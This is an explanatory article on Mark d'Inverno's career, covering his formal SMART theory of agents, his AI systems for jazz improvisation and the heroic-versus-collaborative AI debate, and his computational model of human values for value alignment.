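# Mark d'Inverno: agent theory, jazz and computational models of human values

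## Education, Westminster and a formal theory of agents, to 2006

Mark d'Inverno is a British computer scientist and jazz pianist, now a professor at the Academy of Music of Hong Kong Baptist University. He became known in the 1990s for a formal theory of software agents, which he wrote with Michael Luck, and has since worked on AI that makes music with people and on a computational model of human values. Computer scientists often use "agent" loosely to mean a program that acts to achieve goals, and "multi-agent system" to mean a system in which several agents, human or artificial, interact.

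D'Inverno took a BA in mathematics at Oxford in 1986 and an MSc in computation there in 1988. His Hong Kong Baptist University staff page, *Mark d'Inverno*, lists St Catherine's as his college for the BA. He joined the University of Westminster in 1992 and became professor of computer science there in 2001. The University of Colorado's biographical page, also titled *Mark d'Inverno*, gives those dates and records his move to a chair at Goldsmiths, University of London, in 2006. While at Westminster he completed a doctorate at University College London. His thesis, *Agents, Agency and Autonomy* (1998), presents the theory that he and Luck had begun to publish in 1995. Luck took his own doctorate at University College London in 1993 and taught at Warwick and later at Southampton.

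### An overworked word

Researchers in the 1990s were building agents for air-traffic control, electricity distribution, electronic commerce and computer games, but they did not agree on what the word "agent" meant. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) found incompatible definitions within a single collection of papers. One contributor defined an agent as a "persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose", another as a program that does something for its user that another person could do, and a third as "integrated reasoning processes".

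Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings made the best-known attempt to clarify the term "agent", listing four properties: autonomy, social ability, reactivity to a changing environment, and pro-activeness (goal-directed behaviour). In *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development* (2001), Luck and d'Inverno objected that such lists characterise agents without defining them. Wooldridge and Jennings wanted every agent to have all four properties, but a later survey used three of them to sort agents into separate classes. Some researchers added mobility, the ability to move between host machines, although this only distinguishes one kind of agent. Others included autonomy in their definitions without explaining it.

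In *Formal Agent Development*, d'Inverno and Luck described a second difficulty, a divide between theory and practice. Some groups built applications while others developed sophisticated logics for reasoning about agents, with little contact between them. Sceptics had already warned the field against "premature mathematization". D'Inverno and Luck valued formal models, but only so far as they helped people build real systems.

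That view led them to write their formal specification in Z, a language based on set theory and first-order logic. A formal specification describes a system in mathematical notation, precisely enough to reason about and to build from. Software engineers in industry already used Z, which mattered because the two authors hoped practitioners would read their work. Z also lets an author describe a system in layers, with each definition including the one before it and adding detail.

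### From a tea-cup to an autonomous agent

In *Unifying Agent Systems* (2003), d'Inverno and Luck describe the resulting framework, SMART (Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types). It uses few basic concepts. An attribute is a perceivable feature of the world, such as the fact that a tree is green. An action is a discrete event that can change the world by adding or removing attributes. When a factory robot moves along a car, for example, it removes the attribute of being at the first wheel and adds the attribute of being at the second. An environment is a non-empty set of attributes. A goal is also a non-empty set of attributes, because it is a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about.

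Luck and d'Inverno illustrate the tiers with a tea-cup. The lowest tier is the entity, which is anything with at least one attribute, such as a cup that is stable, blue and hard. An object is an entity with at least one capability, meaning an action that it can perform. Passive abilities count, so the cup is an object because it can support things and contain liquid. An agent is an object with at least one goal. A cup that stands on a table and serves nobody's purpose is only an object, but it becomes a person's agent when that person uses it to store tea or to weigh down a stack of papers.

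In Z the definition of an agent takes three short lines:

```
┌─ Agent ──────────────
│ Object
│ goals : ℙ Goal
├──────────────────────
│ goals ≠ { }
└──────────────────────
```

The box is a schema, the basic unit of a Z specification. Declarations go above the dividing line. Writing *Object* there includes the whole Object schema, with its conditions that the attributes and the capabilities must not be empty. The next line declares a variable, *goals*, with its type after the colon. The symbol ℙ means "set of", so *goals* is a set of items of type Goal. The condition below the line turns an object into an agent by requiring that its set of goals not be { }, the empty set.

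In this account, an observer ascribes to the cup a goal that it satisfies, without having to believe that the cup wants anything. The cup stops being an agent when its use ends, and observers can disagree about when that is. If a customer leaves a half-full cup on a café table, a waiter who thinks the customer still wants the tea will treat the cup as an agent and leave it, while a waiter who thinks the customer has finished will see an object and clear it away.

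The cup can be an agent but not an autonomous one, because its goals come from whoever uses it. If every agent got its goals from another, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno end it with motivations, which they define as desires or preferences that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals. Unlike a goal, a motivation does not describe a state of affairs. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may lead to the goal of robbing a bank. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, and its schema in Z includes *Agent* and adds a non-empty set of motivations.

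Unlike a cup, a robot might generate goals. One imagined robot has three motivations, called achievement, hunger and self-preservation, which are defined as fitting tyres on a production line, keeping up power levels and avoiding breakdowns. Normally it generates goals of attaching tyres. When its power runs low, it may replace the current goal with recharging, and if long work threatens to overheat it, it can generate the goal of pausing. Without the motivations, but still with the goal of fitting tyres, the robot would be an ordinary agent. With no goal at all, it could only move at random and would be an object, unless its movements entertained someone.

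The tiers also differ in what determines behaviour. Each has a function that selects the next set of actions, and its inputs grow with each step up:

```
objectactions : Environment → ℙ Action
agentactions  : ℙ Goal → View → Environment → ℙ Action
autoactions   : ℙ Motivation → ℙ Goal → View → Environment → ℙ Action
```

Everything to the left of the last arrow is an input. An object's action depends only on its environment. An agent's action also depends on its goals and its View, the part of the environment it perceives, which is empty for a cup. An autonomous agent's action depends on its motivations too. Because these can change with circumstances, and can change the agent's goals as a result, Luck and d'Inverno regard an autonomous agent as a "continually re-instantiated non-autonomous agent".

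How does a motivation produce a particular goal? The 1995 framework left this open. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, offered a first answer. Every autonomous agent carries a store of known goals, the *goalbase*, and a function *motiveffect*, which assigns a number to any set of new goals in light of the agent's present motivations and present goals. The agent picks a set *gs* from the goalbase such that, for every other set *os* it could have picked,

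motiveffect(motivations, goals, gs) ≥ motiveffect(motivations, goals, os),

and then adds *gs* to the goals it already has. This is a rule of maximisation, and the difficult part sits inside *motiveffect*. The authors specify what type of function it is but not how to calculate it, and they acknowledge that they have not specified how motivations change in response to the environment.

### Taking on another's goal

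Once goals exist, they can pass from one agent to another. Luck and d'Inverno call an object with no goals a neutral object, and an agent without motivations a server agent. A free cup on a desk is a neutral object, and it becomes a server agent when somebody who wants to store coffee pours it in. Formally, a function takes the object and a set of new goals and returns a server agent with the same attributes and capabilities, whose goals are the new ones plus any the object already had (none, for the cup).

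The case is harder if an office-mate is already using the cup as a paperweight. The newcomer can persuade her to release it, give the cup an additional goal so that they share it, or take it off the papers and fill it with coffee. Taking it destroys the cup's agency as a paperweight and risks a quarrel, so the authors recommend negotiating first. They use an object with no intelligence as their example because the same analysis would hold for a robot that a colleague had set to work.

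In the formal model, an autonomous agent has to adopt goals itself, and it does so only when no other set of goals in its goalbase would have a greater motivational effect. In *Formal Methods and Agent-Based Systems*, Luck and d'Inverno conclude that a truly autonomous agent is always selfish. They were arguing against designs that assume benevolence, in which agents help each other whenever they can. An agent can still appear altruistic, for instance if it is motivated to gain social acceptance. But any goal that an agent adopts counts as serving one of its motivations, so no example of kindness could refute the claim. The claim follows from the definitions and gives little indication of how generous real agents, human or artificial, will be.

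The theory describes multi-agent systems by distinguishing between using something and persuading someone. D'Inverno and Luck say that an agent "engages" a server agent when it uses it for a goal. They reserve "cooperation" for autonomous agents, which could have refused. Engagements can form chains, in which one server agent engages another to pursue the original goal. Every chain must start with an autonomous agent, because only autonomous agents can generate goals. Agent A owns agent B if A comes before B in every chain that includes B. An owner can therefore change what its server agent does without disrupting other agents' plans.

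### The book and the Contract Net

D'Inverno and Luck brought this material together in *Understanding Agent Systems*, which Springer published in 2001. The second edition came out in October 2003 with a copyright date of 2004, so sources give both years. The book builds up the framework and the relations between agents, extends them to agents that model and plan around one another, and then uses them to restate other people's systems and theories in three case studies: the Contract Net; AgentSpeak(L), Anand Rao's language for programming agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions; and Social Dependence Networks, a theory of how agents rely on each other for actions and resources.

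The Contract Net is a protocol for sharing work among the nodes of a network. In *Development and Application of a Formal Agent Framework*, d'Inverno and Luck called it by far the most successful technique in multi-agent systems, and gave a compact version of the case study. A node with a task it cannot do alone broadcasts an announcement, and other nodes decide whether to bid. The announcing node picks the best bid and becomes the manager of the contract, while the winning bidder becomes the contractor and may subcontract parts of the work. At the end, the manager sends a termination message.

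Translated into SMART, a node is an object, a task is a goal, and a node with a task is an agent. A contract consists of a task, a manager and a contractor, under two conditions:

man ≠ con and task ∈ man.goals ∩ con.goals

Here ∈ means "is a member of" and ∩ gives the members that two sets share, so the manager and the contractor must be different agents and the task must be a goal of both. The definition of engagement has the same two conditions, with a client and a server in place of the manager and the contractor.

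Each step of the protocol then becomes an operation with explicit conditions. An announcement names its sender, its recipients, the task and an eligibility requirement, which is a set of attributes and actions that a contractor must have. The sender must have the task as a goal and must not meet the requirement itself. A node may bid only if it received the announcement, did not send it, and is interested. Its bid lists attributes and actions it has that satisfy the requirement. A *rating* function gives each bid a natural number, and the highest wins. The task becomes one of the winner's goals, so a node that had been idle changes from an object into an agent. Termination removes the goal, and a contractor with no other goals becomes an object again.

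The Contract Net protocol was designed by others yet fits the framework closely, which is some evidence that the framework is general. The specification includes a relation for whether a node is interested in a task and a function for how a manager rates a bid, but it doesn't define either. Anyone who wanted to run a Contract Net would still have to write both.

### Is everything an agent, and how does one build one?

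Luck and d'Inverno hold that any object, computational or not, can be an agent once it serves a purpose, even the cup in a cup of tea. They concede that the cup is "counter-intuitive" and that robots are a more natural example. So broad a definition is open to the complaint that it makes the word useless. The complaint is awkward for them because they cite with approval Wooldridge's warning that "agent" will become empty unless it is reserved for systems that merit the label. They support their definition with the dictionary. Wooldridge and Jennings had quoted its first sense of "agent", one who exerts power or produces an effect, but had omitted its second, one who acts for another, which Luck and d'Inverno treat as the defining sense.

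The SMART definitions work well for describing how something is used. If a cup is holding down an office-mate's papers, that matters to her and to anyone who wants the cup. The definitions are less useful for distinguishing the new software of the 1990s from the old, a problem Stan Franklin and Art Graesser raised in their paper "Is it an Agent, or just a Program?" Under the SMART definitions, a program that serves a purpose is both a program and an agent. Luck and d'Inverno accept this, classing programs as agents and programmers as autonomous agents.

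The theory therefore uses autonomy to make the distinction that others hoped to make with agency. Some colleagues allowed degrees of autonomy, but under this theory an agent is either autonomous or not. The only formal requirement is that its set of motivations is not empty. A designer may have installed those motivations, as somebody presumably did for the tyre-fitting robot.

The other complaint is that SMART describes agents without explaining how to build them. D'Inverno and Luck had themselves named this lack of direction as a major criticism of formal work. They describe an early response, a C++ program in which the agent class inherits from the object class and the autonomous agent class inherits from the agent class, just as the Z schemas include one another. The program reproduced the hierarchy in code but did not specify what should happen inside an agent.

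Ashri, Luck and d'Inverno give a fuller reply in *From SMART to Agent Systems Development* (2005), where they concede the point outright. SMART, they write, is suitable for describing agents but lacks the features needed to construct them, because it takes an observer's view and covers the "what", not the "why or how". When a neutral object becomes a server agent, for example, the framework records the change of status but not what happened inside the object. Their extension, actSMART, keeps the description and adds separate specifications of the agent's structure and behaviour.

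The structure has four types of component. Sensors collect information, infostores keep it, controllers make decisions and actuators change the environment. Only infostores have memory, so a controller that needs past information must get it from one of them. Components exchange statements that inform, request or order an action, but they hold no information about where their statements come from or go. A surrounding shell routes the statements, and the behavioural specification consists of the links the shell maintains and the order in which it runs the components. A developer can therefore replace a component without rewriting the components linked to it. If a thermometer reports in Celsius and a controller needs Fahrenheit, the link between them can convert the reading.

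To test the design, Ashri and colleagues used it to build an agent of the AgentSpeak(L) type. Infostores hold the agent's beliefs, plans and intentions. One controller selects plans, another selects which intention to act on, and two more translate between these components and any sensors or actuators not made for them. The test answers the objection in part, because Luck and d'Inverno had already specified this architecture in SMART, and readers can therefore follow the whole route from the abstract definitions to a working architecture. It provides less evidence about whether developers with a new problem would build better agents this way, or build them faster. Scopus, a citation index, lists four citations of the article by Ashri and colleagues, which suggests that few other researchers developed the construction model further.

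## Goldsmiths, jazz and AI for musicians, 2006 to the present

D'Inverno was professor of computer science at Goldsmiths from 2006 to 2024. He headed the computing department from 2007 to 2011 and spent a sabbatical in Barcelona and Paris in 2011/12. In 2013 he became Pro-Warden (the equivalent of pro-vice-chancellor) for research and enterprise, a post that ended in 2016 according to his Academia Europaea page and in 2017 according to his Goldsmiths page. He was then Pro-Warden for international matters until 2020. He now holds a chair in music and performing arts at Hong Kong Baptist University.

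Over the same period he worked to get artistic practice recognised as research. In practice research, a composition or performance is part of both the investigation and the result. D'Inverno thought such work "under-represented and underappreciated" in Britain. He co-founded the Practice Research Advisory Group in 2018 and co-supervised a project on the subject, published in 2021, for Research England, a public funding body. According to his Hong Kong Baptist University page, he was also deputy convenor of the creative arts panel in Hong Kong's 2020 Research Assessment Exercise, where he drafted the panel's guidelines and selected its members.

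He has also played jazz professionally since the 1980s, mostly as a bandleader. In 2009 he met François Pachet, a guitarist and computer scientist at Sony's Computer Science Laboratory in Paris, and they began to work together on music and research. Their album *Count On It*, which the Mark d'Inverno Quintet recorded, has 14 pieces by the two of them, according to Pachet's website. It went online in October 2014 as part of Flow Machines, Pachet's research project on AI and musical creativity. All About Jazz reports that the pair documented the whole composition process, hoping to learn something analytical from it.

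One of these records survives as the *Log of Differences for You can Count on It* (2013), which tracks one tune through 15 versions. The comments from February 2012 are about voicings and chords. Those from June mention "edits after playing with Ed", presumably Ed Jones of the quintet, and in July the tune loses one of its B sections after a visit from someone called Ray. The comments show how much the piece changed through contact with other players, but they rarely include reasons why one version was better than the last.

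### The Reflexive Looper

A solo jazz musician has to supply bass, harmony and melody at once, which is very hard on a guitar. Many guitarists use a loop pedal, which records a few bars and repeats them while the player improvises on top. The loop never varies, so it soon sounds canned. *Reflexive Loopers for Solo Musical Improvisation* (Pachet, Roy and colleagues, 2013), which d'Inverno co-wrote, described a looper that responds to the player.

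The musician first gives the system a tempo and a chord sequence. As he plays, it records each bar and classifies it as bass, chords or melody. It then supplies whatever he is not playing, as the other members of a trio would: bass and chords under a solo, for instance, or bass and a solo over chords. It uses only bars that he has played earlier in the same performance, and each must fit the current chord. Among the candidates it picks the one closest to his present playing in energy, number of notes struck and brightness of sound. If *u* is what he is playing and *b* is a recorded bar, the distance is

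d(u, b) = √[(energy_u − energy_b)² + (hits_u − hits_b)² + (brightness_u − brightness_b)²]

and the smallest distance wins. Quiet playing therefore brings back quiet chords and sparse bass lines. If he has not yet recorded anything suitable, the system stays silent.

All of this depends on classifying the bars correctly. Pachet and colleagues recorded a guitarist improvising on eight jazz standards, playing each once as bass, once as chords and once as melody. They trained a classifier on the 315 bars of one tune, "Bluesette", using eight features such as average pitch and the share of notes sounding together. They report F-measures (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.97 to 0.99 on the other seven tunes. The published counts add up to all eight tunes, so they seem to include the training bars. But even if all 58 errors fell on the 3,669 new bars, the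 error rate would be under 2%. A more serious limit is that the bars came from one guitarist.

The musical evidence is more limited. Pachet demonstrated the system in a performance of Miles Davis's "Solar" lasting 2 minutes 50 seconds. The paper reports that musicians enjoyed the system much more than loop pedals or backing recordings, but gives no figures and leaves a comparison of concerts with and without it for later. According to the abstract of *Rethinking Reflexive Looper for structured pop music* (2017), which describes a successor system, the original worked well for jazz guitar but did not suit pop songs.

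### Heroic and collaborative AI

The looper became the main musical example in a broader argument about what AI should do for the arts. D'Inverno and McCormack (2015), in *Heroic vs Collaborative AI for the Arts*, wrote as artists, as AI researchers and as members of an audience. Jon McCormack is a digital artist and computer scientist at Monash University in Australia. Set out in order, their argument runs:

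1. Agent research has two traditions. One tries to build a single autonomous agent that equals human intelligence, and the other studies how agents communicate, negotiate and collaborate.
2. In art, the first tradition leads to heroic AI, software meant to make art on its own. The second leads to collaborative AI, which provokes, challenges and supports people in their own creative practice.
3. Audiences value art partly because somebody chose to make it and went through a process to do so.
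4. A machine programmed to make art has not made that choice, and its artistic motivations are those of the people behind it.
5. Heroic AI will therefore struggle to hold an audience's interest, however good its output.
6. Artists want a collaborator that stimulates them but serves their artistic goals.
7. AI researchers should therefore concentrate on collaborative AI.

D'Inverno and McCormack see no reason in principle why software should not match or exceed human work, and their argument does not depend on machines lacking ability. They reject the philosopher Anthony O'Hear's objection that machines cannot originate art because art rests on shared human experience. Their doubt is about how people would receive the work. They point out that paintings by elephants attract brief curiosity, but nobody builds museums for them. Chess programs beat grandmasters, yet the public has little interest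 in watching two programs play each other. These comparisons make the third premise plausible, but they are analogies, not studies of audiences.

Their example for the fourth premise is AARON, the painting program that the artist Harold Cohen spent decades developing. Once AARON began an image, Cohen did not intervene until the image was finished. But he kept rewriting the code to get new kinds of work, and he threw away most of the output. D'Inverno and McCormack conclude that AARON served Cohen's motivations, much as Damien Hirst's assistants serve Hirst's.

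That conclusion is hard to reconcile with SMART, the framework d'Inverno built with Luck, which the 2015 paper uses to distinguish agency from autonomy. SMART does not rule out motivations installed by a designer, so a painting program that generated its own goals from a built-in preference for novelty would count as autonomous. D'Inverno and McCormack partly anticipate this objection by asking whether anyone would be interested in the output of a system that had been given a desire to please or to be respected. But their question makes the argument depend on the audience again, rather than on autonomy.

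The sixth premise is a guess about other artists, which they introduce with "what we suspect". Their own example fits it poorly. They write, "The Lennon in all of us wants a McCartney", but Lennon gained from a partner who had ambitions and tastes of his own. The looper has neither, which makes it a better model of a responsive instrument than of a songwriting partner, and they think this lack is why it works.

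They also worry about tools that ordinary people use. Automatic smile detection in cameras and ready-made "retro" filters impose a single idea of a good picture on everyone's photographs. If software takes over the main creative decisions, they argue, users become lazy and their work becomes more alike.

### Dewey, Colton and the place of art

The American philosopher John Dewey put a similar emphasis on process in *Art as Experience* (1934). He distinguished the art product, such as a painting on a wall, from the work of art, which is what the product does in somebody's experience. A painter makes a mark, takes in its effect and responds with another. A viewer has to do something similar to get anything from the picture. The 2015 paper does not cite Dewey, but its description of art as "a continuing process of negotiation" is close to his view. In *Design Considerations for Real-Time Collaboration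 with Creative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), McCormack, Hutchings and colleagues, including d'Inverno, open their discussion of evaluation with a line from Dewey on self-criticism. They hold that creativity lies in the process and experience of making as well as in the final output, and they criticise much creative AI for focusing too much on the product.

On Dewey's account, a program that produces a picture without undergoing anything does only half of what making art involves. But Dewey also gives the audience a part in the work. If a listener has a full experience of a piece of music, it is hard to see why he would deny that art took place, whoever or whatever wrote the notes. His philosophy supports building tools that enrich an artist's experience more than it supports the prediction that machine-made work will fail to move audiences.

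Simon Colton, a British computer scientist, argues the other side. He has spent many years on The Painting Fool, a program he hopes people will one day take seriously as a creative artist in its own right. His chapter about it opens *Computers and Creativity* (2012), which McCormack and d'Inverno edited. Colton argues that people will not regard software as creative unless they see skill, appreciation and imagination in what it does. The programmer's job is then to hand creative responsibilities to the software one at a time: choosing a subject, choosing a style, judging the results and explaining them.

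The two sides agree that software could produce impressive pictures, but they disagree about what happens when a programmer hands over a decision. Cohen discarded most of AARON's images, and Colton would see that selection as a task the software has yet to take on. D'Inverno and McCormack reply that even if a machine is programmed to choose, the choice still traces back to the programmer. A defender of Colton could answer that human artists also get their standards from teachers, rivals and buyers, and nobody credits those people with the paintings. D'Inverno and McCormack do not develop a reply to this in their 2015 paper. Their argument about purpose is stronger. Even if Colton succeeded, the result would be one more artist, whereas a good collaborative system could help every artist who used it.

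Song generators such as Suno and Udio complicate the distinction, because the software produces the whole song, as in heroic AI, while the companies present the user as the songwriter. Ben Tal and Dolan (2024), in *The Odd Couple*, object that such products promise to remove the need for musicianship, and propose AI as a live improvising partner instead. In a lecture reported by Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) in the *Yangcheng Evening News*, Li Xiaobing, who heads the department of music AI at China's Central Conservatory of Music, said that AI can now compose, write lyrics and sing in voices that listeners cannot tell from real ones. He argued that once machine-made music can move an audience, the belief that only people can be artists needs reconsidering. His argument counts against the fifth premise, although being moved by one song is a weaker test than the sustained interest d'Inverno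 and McCormack had in mind.

### A drummer with a face

Human improvisers watch each other as well as listen. A software partner has no posture or eye contact, so the musician has to guess what it will do next from the sound alone. *In a Silent Way* (McCormack, Llano Rodriguez, d'Inverno and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it would help if the musician and the software also exchanged signals outside the music.

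The researchers built an AI drummer and trained it on three hours of duets between human drummers and a saxophonist or clarinettist. The drummer is a neural network that predicts each bar from the previous three, dividing each beat into 12 steps. At each step it gives a probability to each of 451 possible events and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The researchers also used the probabilities to calculate the network's confidence, which they showed as a cartoon face on a screen. The face smiled and held the player's gaze when confidence was high, and frowned and looked away when it was low. A wristband measured changes in the player's skin conductance, a rough sign of arousal and attention, and sent them to the network.

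Seven experienced improvisers each played four three-minute sessions, 28 in all. The face was truthful in some sessions, deceptive in others (showing high confidence when the real value was low, and vice versa), and featureless in the rest. After each session, the player filled in a questionnaire on flow, the state of being fully absorbed in a task. The researchers averaged three of its items into an index out of 5.

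| Face | Mean flow index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| Absent | 3.74 | 0.61 |
| Deceptive | 3.57 | 0.76 |

McCormack and colleagues report that the gap between truthful and deceptive faces is significant at the 99% level, but their own figures do not support this. The 95% interval they give for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.83, which barely excludes zero, and a paired t-test on the seven players' published scores gives a p-value of about 0.2. Four players scored higher with the truthful face, one scored the same and two scored lower. One player, whose score went from 2.00 to 3.67, accounts for more than half of the average gain. The direction of the result fits the hypothesis, but seven people are too few to establish it.

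The skin-conductance signal had no detectable effect on the players' flow and did not help the network predict the drumming. The researchers suspect that arm movements swamped the signal, since an earlier study that found useful information in skin conductance put its sensor on the ankle.

They also tested whether listeners could hear a difference. One of the researchers, a saxophonist, recorded 16 tracks with the drummer, and the team chose six at random to make three pairs, each with one truthful and one deceptive track. Of 100 people recruited online, 96 passed the checks. In the three pairs, 51%, 65% and 60% found the truthful track better balanced between drums and saxophone. The paper gives an overall figure of 55%, although the three pairs average 59%. The preference is modest either way, and all the recordings featured the same saxophonist, who had helped design the study.

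### From Markov models to a deep network

D'Inverno's longest-running musical project is a series of improvising programs that he developed with Matthew Yee-King, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths. The older ones use variable-order Markov models, which store sequences of notes along with the notes that followed them. To choose a new note, the program finds the longest stretch of recent playing that matches a stored sequence, then picks from the notes that followed it. The stored sequences can come from the person at the keyboard, in which case the program plays roughly in that person's style.

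In 2020 d'Inverno played piano with one of these programs at AI for Good, a United Nations summit on uses of AI, and the percussionist Alon Ilsar joined them from the other side of the world (Smith, 2020, *Improvising with an AI musician*). According to *Conversations with our Digital Selves* (Yee-King and d'Inverno, 2023), the programs had by then been in development for 15 years. They had played piano and drums, controlled live effects and appeared in concerts, some of them broadcast on national radio. Both amateurs and professionals could use them without the developers present. This is some evidence that the programs are useful, but it comes from their developers and includes no comparison with other ways of practising or performing.

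The 2015 paper praised the looper for having no musical intentions, but the language of these later papers has moved away from that argument. Yee-King and d'Inverno call their program an "autonomous music improviser". In the 2020 design paper, McCormack and colleagues want a machine that initiates ideas and becomes an active creative partner. The artist's goals still come first, but the machine has more freedom in pursuing them.

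Yee-King has since turned to a "deep network improviser", which replaces the Markov model with a neural network. D'Inverno had his first session with it in 2024. In *Improvisation and future directions for AI and Music*, a talk at the trade body techUK in London, Yee-King (2025) listed a plugin added that year for converting between audio and MIDI, the standard digital format for notes. He planned to work next on ethically sourced training data and a language model inside the plugin. His slides present d'Inverno's session as an example and include no measurements, so it is unclear whether the network makes a better partner than its predecessors.

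D'Inverno took part in two seminars on music and AI in Barcelona in 2025, alongside Yee-King and the saxophonist and flautist Finn Peters. At the second, the musicians spent an afternoon trying out improvisation software, according to IIIA-CSIC's *Second Workshop HARMON.IA* (2025). Yee-King and Peters performed with AI systems at the Palau de la Música Catalana in February 2026. D'Inverno is not among the performers named in IIIA-CSIC's *ARTIFICIA LIVE 2026* (2026), but the concert continued the approach he had argued for, with professional musicians improvising beside the systems' programmers.

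## Barcelona and a computational model of human values, 2011 to the present

D'Inverno's work on values grew out of a long collaboration with IIIA-CSIC, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, where he spent part of his 2011/12 sabbatical. Carles Sierra, Pablo Noriega and their colleagues there were studying electronic institutions, in which software enforces explicit rules on participating agents. In an auction, for example, the rules set who may bid and when, what counts as a valid bid and what the winner owes. The bidders may be programs written by different people, and the institution cannot inspect their reasoning, so it controls only what they can say and do. With Sierra, Noriega, Luck and Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar, d'Inverno published *Communicating Open Systems* (2012), which specifies the data and operations that such an institution needs.

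Online institutions apply the same idea to communities of people and programs. D'Inverno wrote two papers about them with Noriega, Harko Verhagen and Julian Padget. The second, *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions* (2023), is about the problem he has worked on since, which is how to build AI whose behaviour accords with human values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this problem prominent by arguing that AI should aim at intelligence "provably aligned with human values". An institution is one way to approach it, because its rules bind every participant, regardless of how each one works internally.

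But software can enforce an unfair rule perfectly. Sierra, Noriega, Nardine Osman and others at IIIA-CSIC therefore proposed a test for the rules themselves. As *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) summarises it, a rule aligns with a value to the extent that it leads to states of the world that promote the value. To test a rule for gender equality, one might calculate the pay gap in the states the rule leads to. The test needs a formula for each value, but most AI research used values only as labels, such as the word "fairness".

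### Values beside beliefs, goals and norms

In *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), Osman and d'Inverno proposed a general way to turn a value's label into a formula. They gave a fuller account in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), describing their model as, to their knowledge, the first formal one that represents human values explicitly for computers.

AI researchers have usually directed behaviour through rewards, through norms (the rules of a group) or through an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Osman and d'Inverno want to use values alongside these. They argue that if an outcome upholds a value, the behaviour that produced it is aligned with that value, and so is whatever led to the behaviour, whether a norm or a personal belief. A system that can evaluate outcomes could therefore assess its own rules and explain its choices to the people affected.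 However, a good outcome is weak evidence that the norm or belief behind it is aligned, since a reckless decision can turn out well by luck. Checking a rule over many outcomes is safer than judging a single decision by its result.

Values have much the same role in the new model as motivations had in SMART, and the model is partly an attempt to calculate the kind of effect that d'Inverno and Luck left unspecified there.

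Osman and d'Inverno drew their account of values from social psychology, above all from Shalom Schwartz. He and Wolfgang Bilsky found five features that recur in definitions of values: they are concepts or beliefs, they concern desirable end states or behaviour, they transcend specific situations, they guide choices and evaluations, and people rank them by importance. Osman and d'Inverno keep the second, fourth and fifth features in their model. They treat values as abstract concepts but take no position on whether they are beliefs.

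The main disagreement is over the third feature. Schwartz proposed ten universal values in a fixed structure, so that people and groups differ only in how important they consider each one. Osman and d'Inverno let the structure change as well, because they found that communities using the same word meant different things by it. They also refine his rating scale, which runs from −1 for a value that someone opposes to 7 for one of supreme importance. Their scale runs from −1 to 1 and allows degrees of opposition.

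### The taxonomy

The model represents a value as a value taxonomy, V = (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes. Some are labels for abstract concepts, and the others, called property nodes, state conditions that a computer can check. E is a set of edges, each running from a more general node to a more specific one. I is a function that assigns each node an importance, which may be undefined. A node may have more than one parent ("equal treatment" can come under both "social justice" and "equality"), but no path may loop back on itself, and a property node may not have nodes below it.

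Their main example is uHelp, a phone app from IIIA-CSIC through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. Prospective users told the designers that fairness mattered to them. An association of single-parent families in Barcelona took it to mean balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. A community supporting older people rejected this, since its members should feel free to ask without volunteering. For them fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy holds both meanings:

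```
fairness
├─ reciprocity
│   └─ balanced give and take
│       ├─ p1: requests in proportion to offers of help
│       └─ p2: requests in proportion to times chosen to help
└─ fair treatment
    ├─ balanced division of labour
    │   └─ p3: tasks spread evenly over the volunteers
    └─ fitting reward (no property yet)
```

If nobody ever picks a volunteer, the app would stop her from asking for help under p2, even though she had offered it many times. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community adding p1 for that reason.

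A computer needs only the property nodes to score behaviour. Osman and d'Inverno keep the upper levels for people, who can use them to see where they disagree and to discuss changes. This use is plausible, but they report no trial in which a group reached agreement more easily with a taxonomy than without one.

Importance has to be coherent, which means that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno require that the order of the children not matter, that children of equal importance give the parent that same importance, and that raising a child's importance never lower its parent's. Together these conditions require some kind of average, and they choose the simple mean. An algorithm can then calculate missing values. For example, if a parent has importance 0.6 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other must have 0.4.

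A context, such as a particular community, keeps the nodes and edges of the general taxonomy but has its own importance values. In the community for older people, p1 and p2 have an importance of 0 and p3 has an importance of 0.9. Osman and d'Inverno write that the nodes above p3 inherit the 0.9. Under their averaging rule, however, fairness gets only 0.45, because the average includes its reciprocity branch, which has an importance of 0. Fairness gets 0.9 only if that branch is removed first.

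Each taxonomy also belongs to an individual or a collective. Osman and d'Inverno write Vˣ for the taxonomy that x holds and Vˣ>ʸ for what x believes y's taxonomy to be. A collective's taxonomy describes the group as a whole, and some members may disagree with it. The model does not specify who decides the values. A manufacturer might set those of a care robot, an elected board those of a hospital, and a vote of all users those of an app.

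### Scoring behaviour

To measure how well an entity *e* (a person, program or community) lives up to a taxonomy in context *c*, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the importance of each property by the degree to which *e* satisfies it, written sd, and then average the results:

A(e, V_c) = Σ I_c(p) · sd(e, p) / |N_φ,c|

The sum runs over the property nodes, and |N_φ,c| is how many there are. In their example, a mutual-aid community gives p1 an importance of 1 and p3 an importance of 0.5. Its incentives to volunteer satisfy p1 to degree 0.5, and its rules for sharing out tasks satisfy p3 to degree 0.9. These are invented figures, not measurements from uHelp. The alignment is

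(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475

The highest possible fairness score in this example is 0.75, so 0.475 is more than halfway to perfect fairness. The formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance, so a community that satisfied both properties completely would score (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Dividing by total importance, 1.5, would give 0.63 for the example and 1 for perfect behaviour. The choice does not affect comparisons between two sets of rules under one taxonomy, but it does affect comparisons between communities, because a group that cares moderately about everything has a lower maximum score than one that cares intensely.

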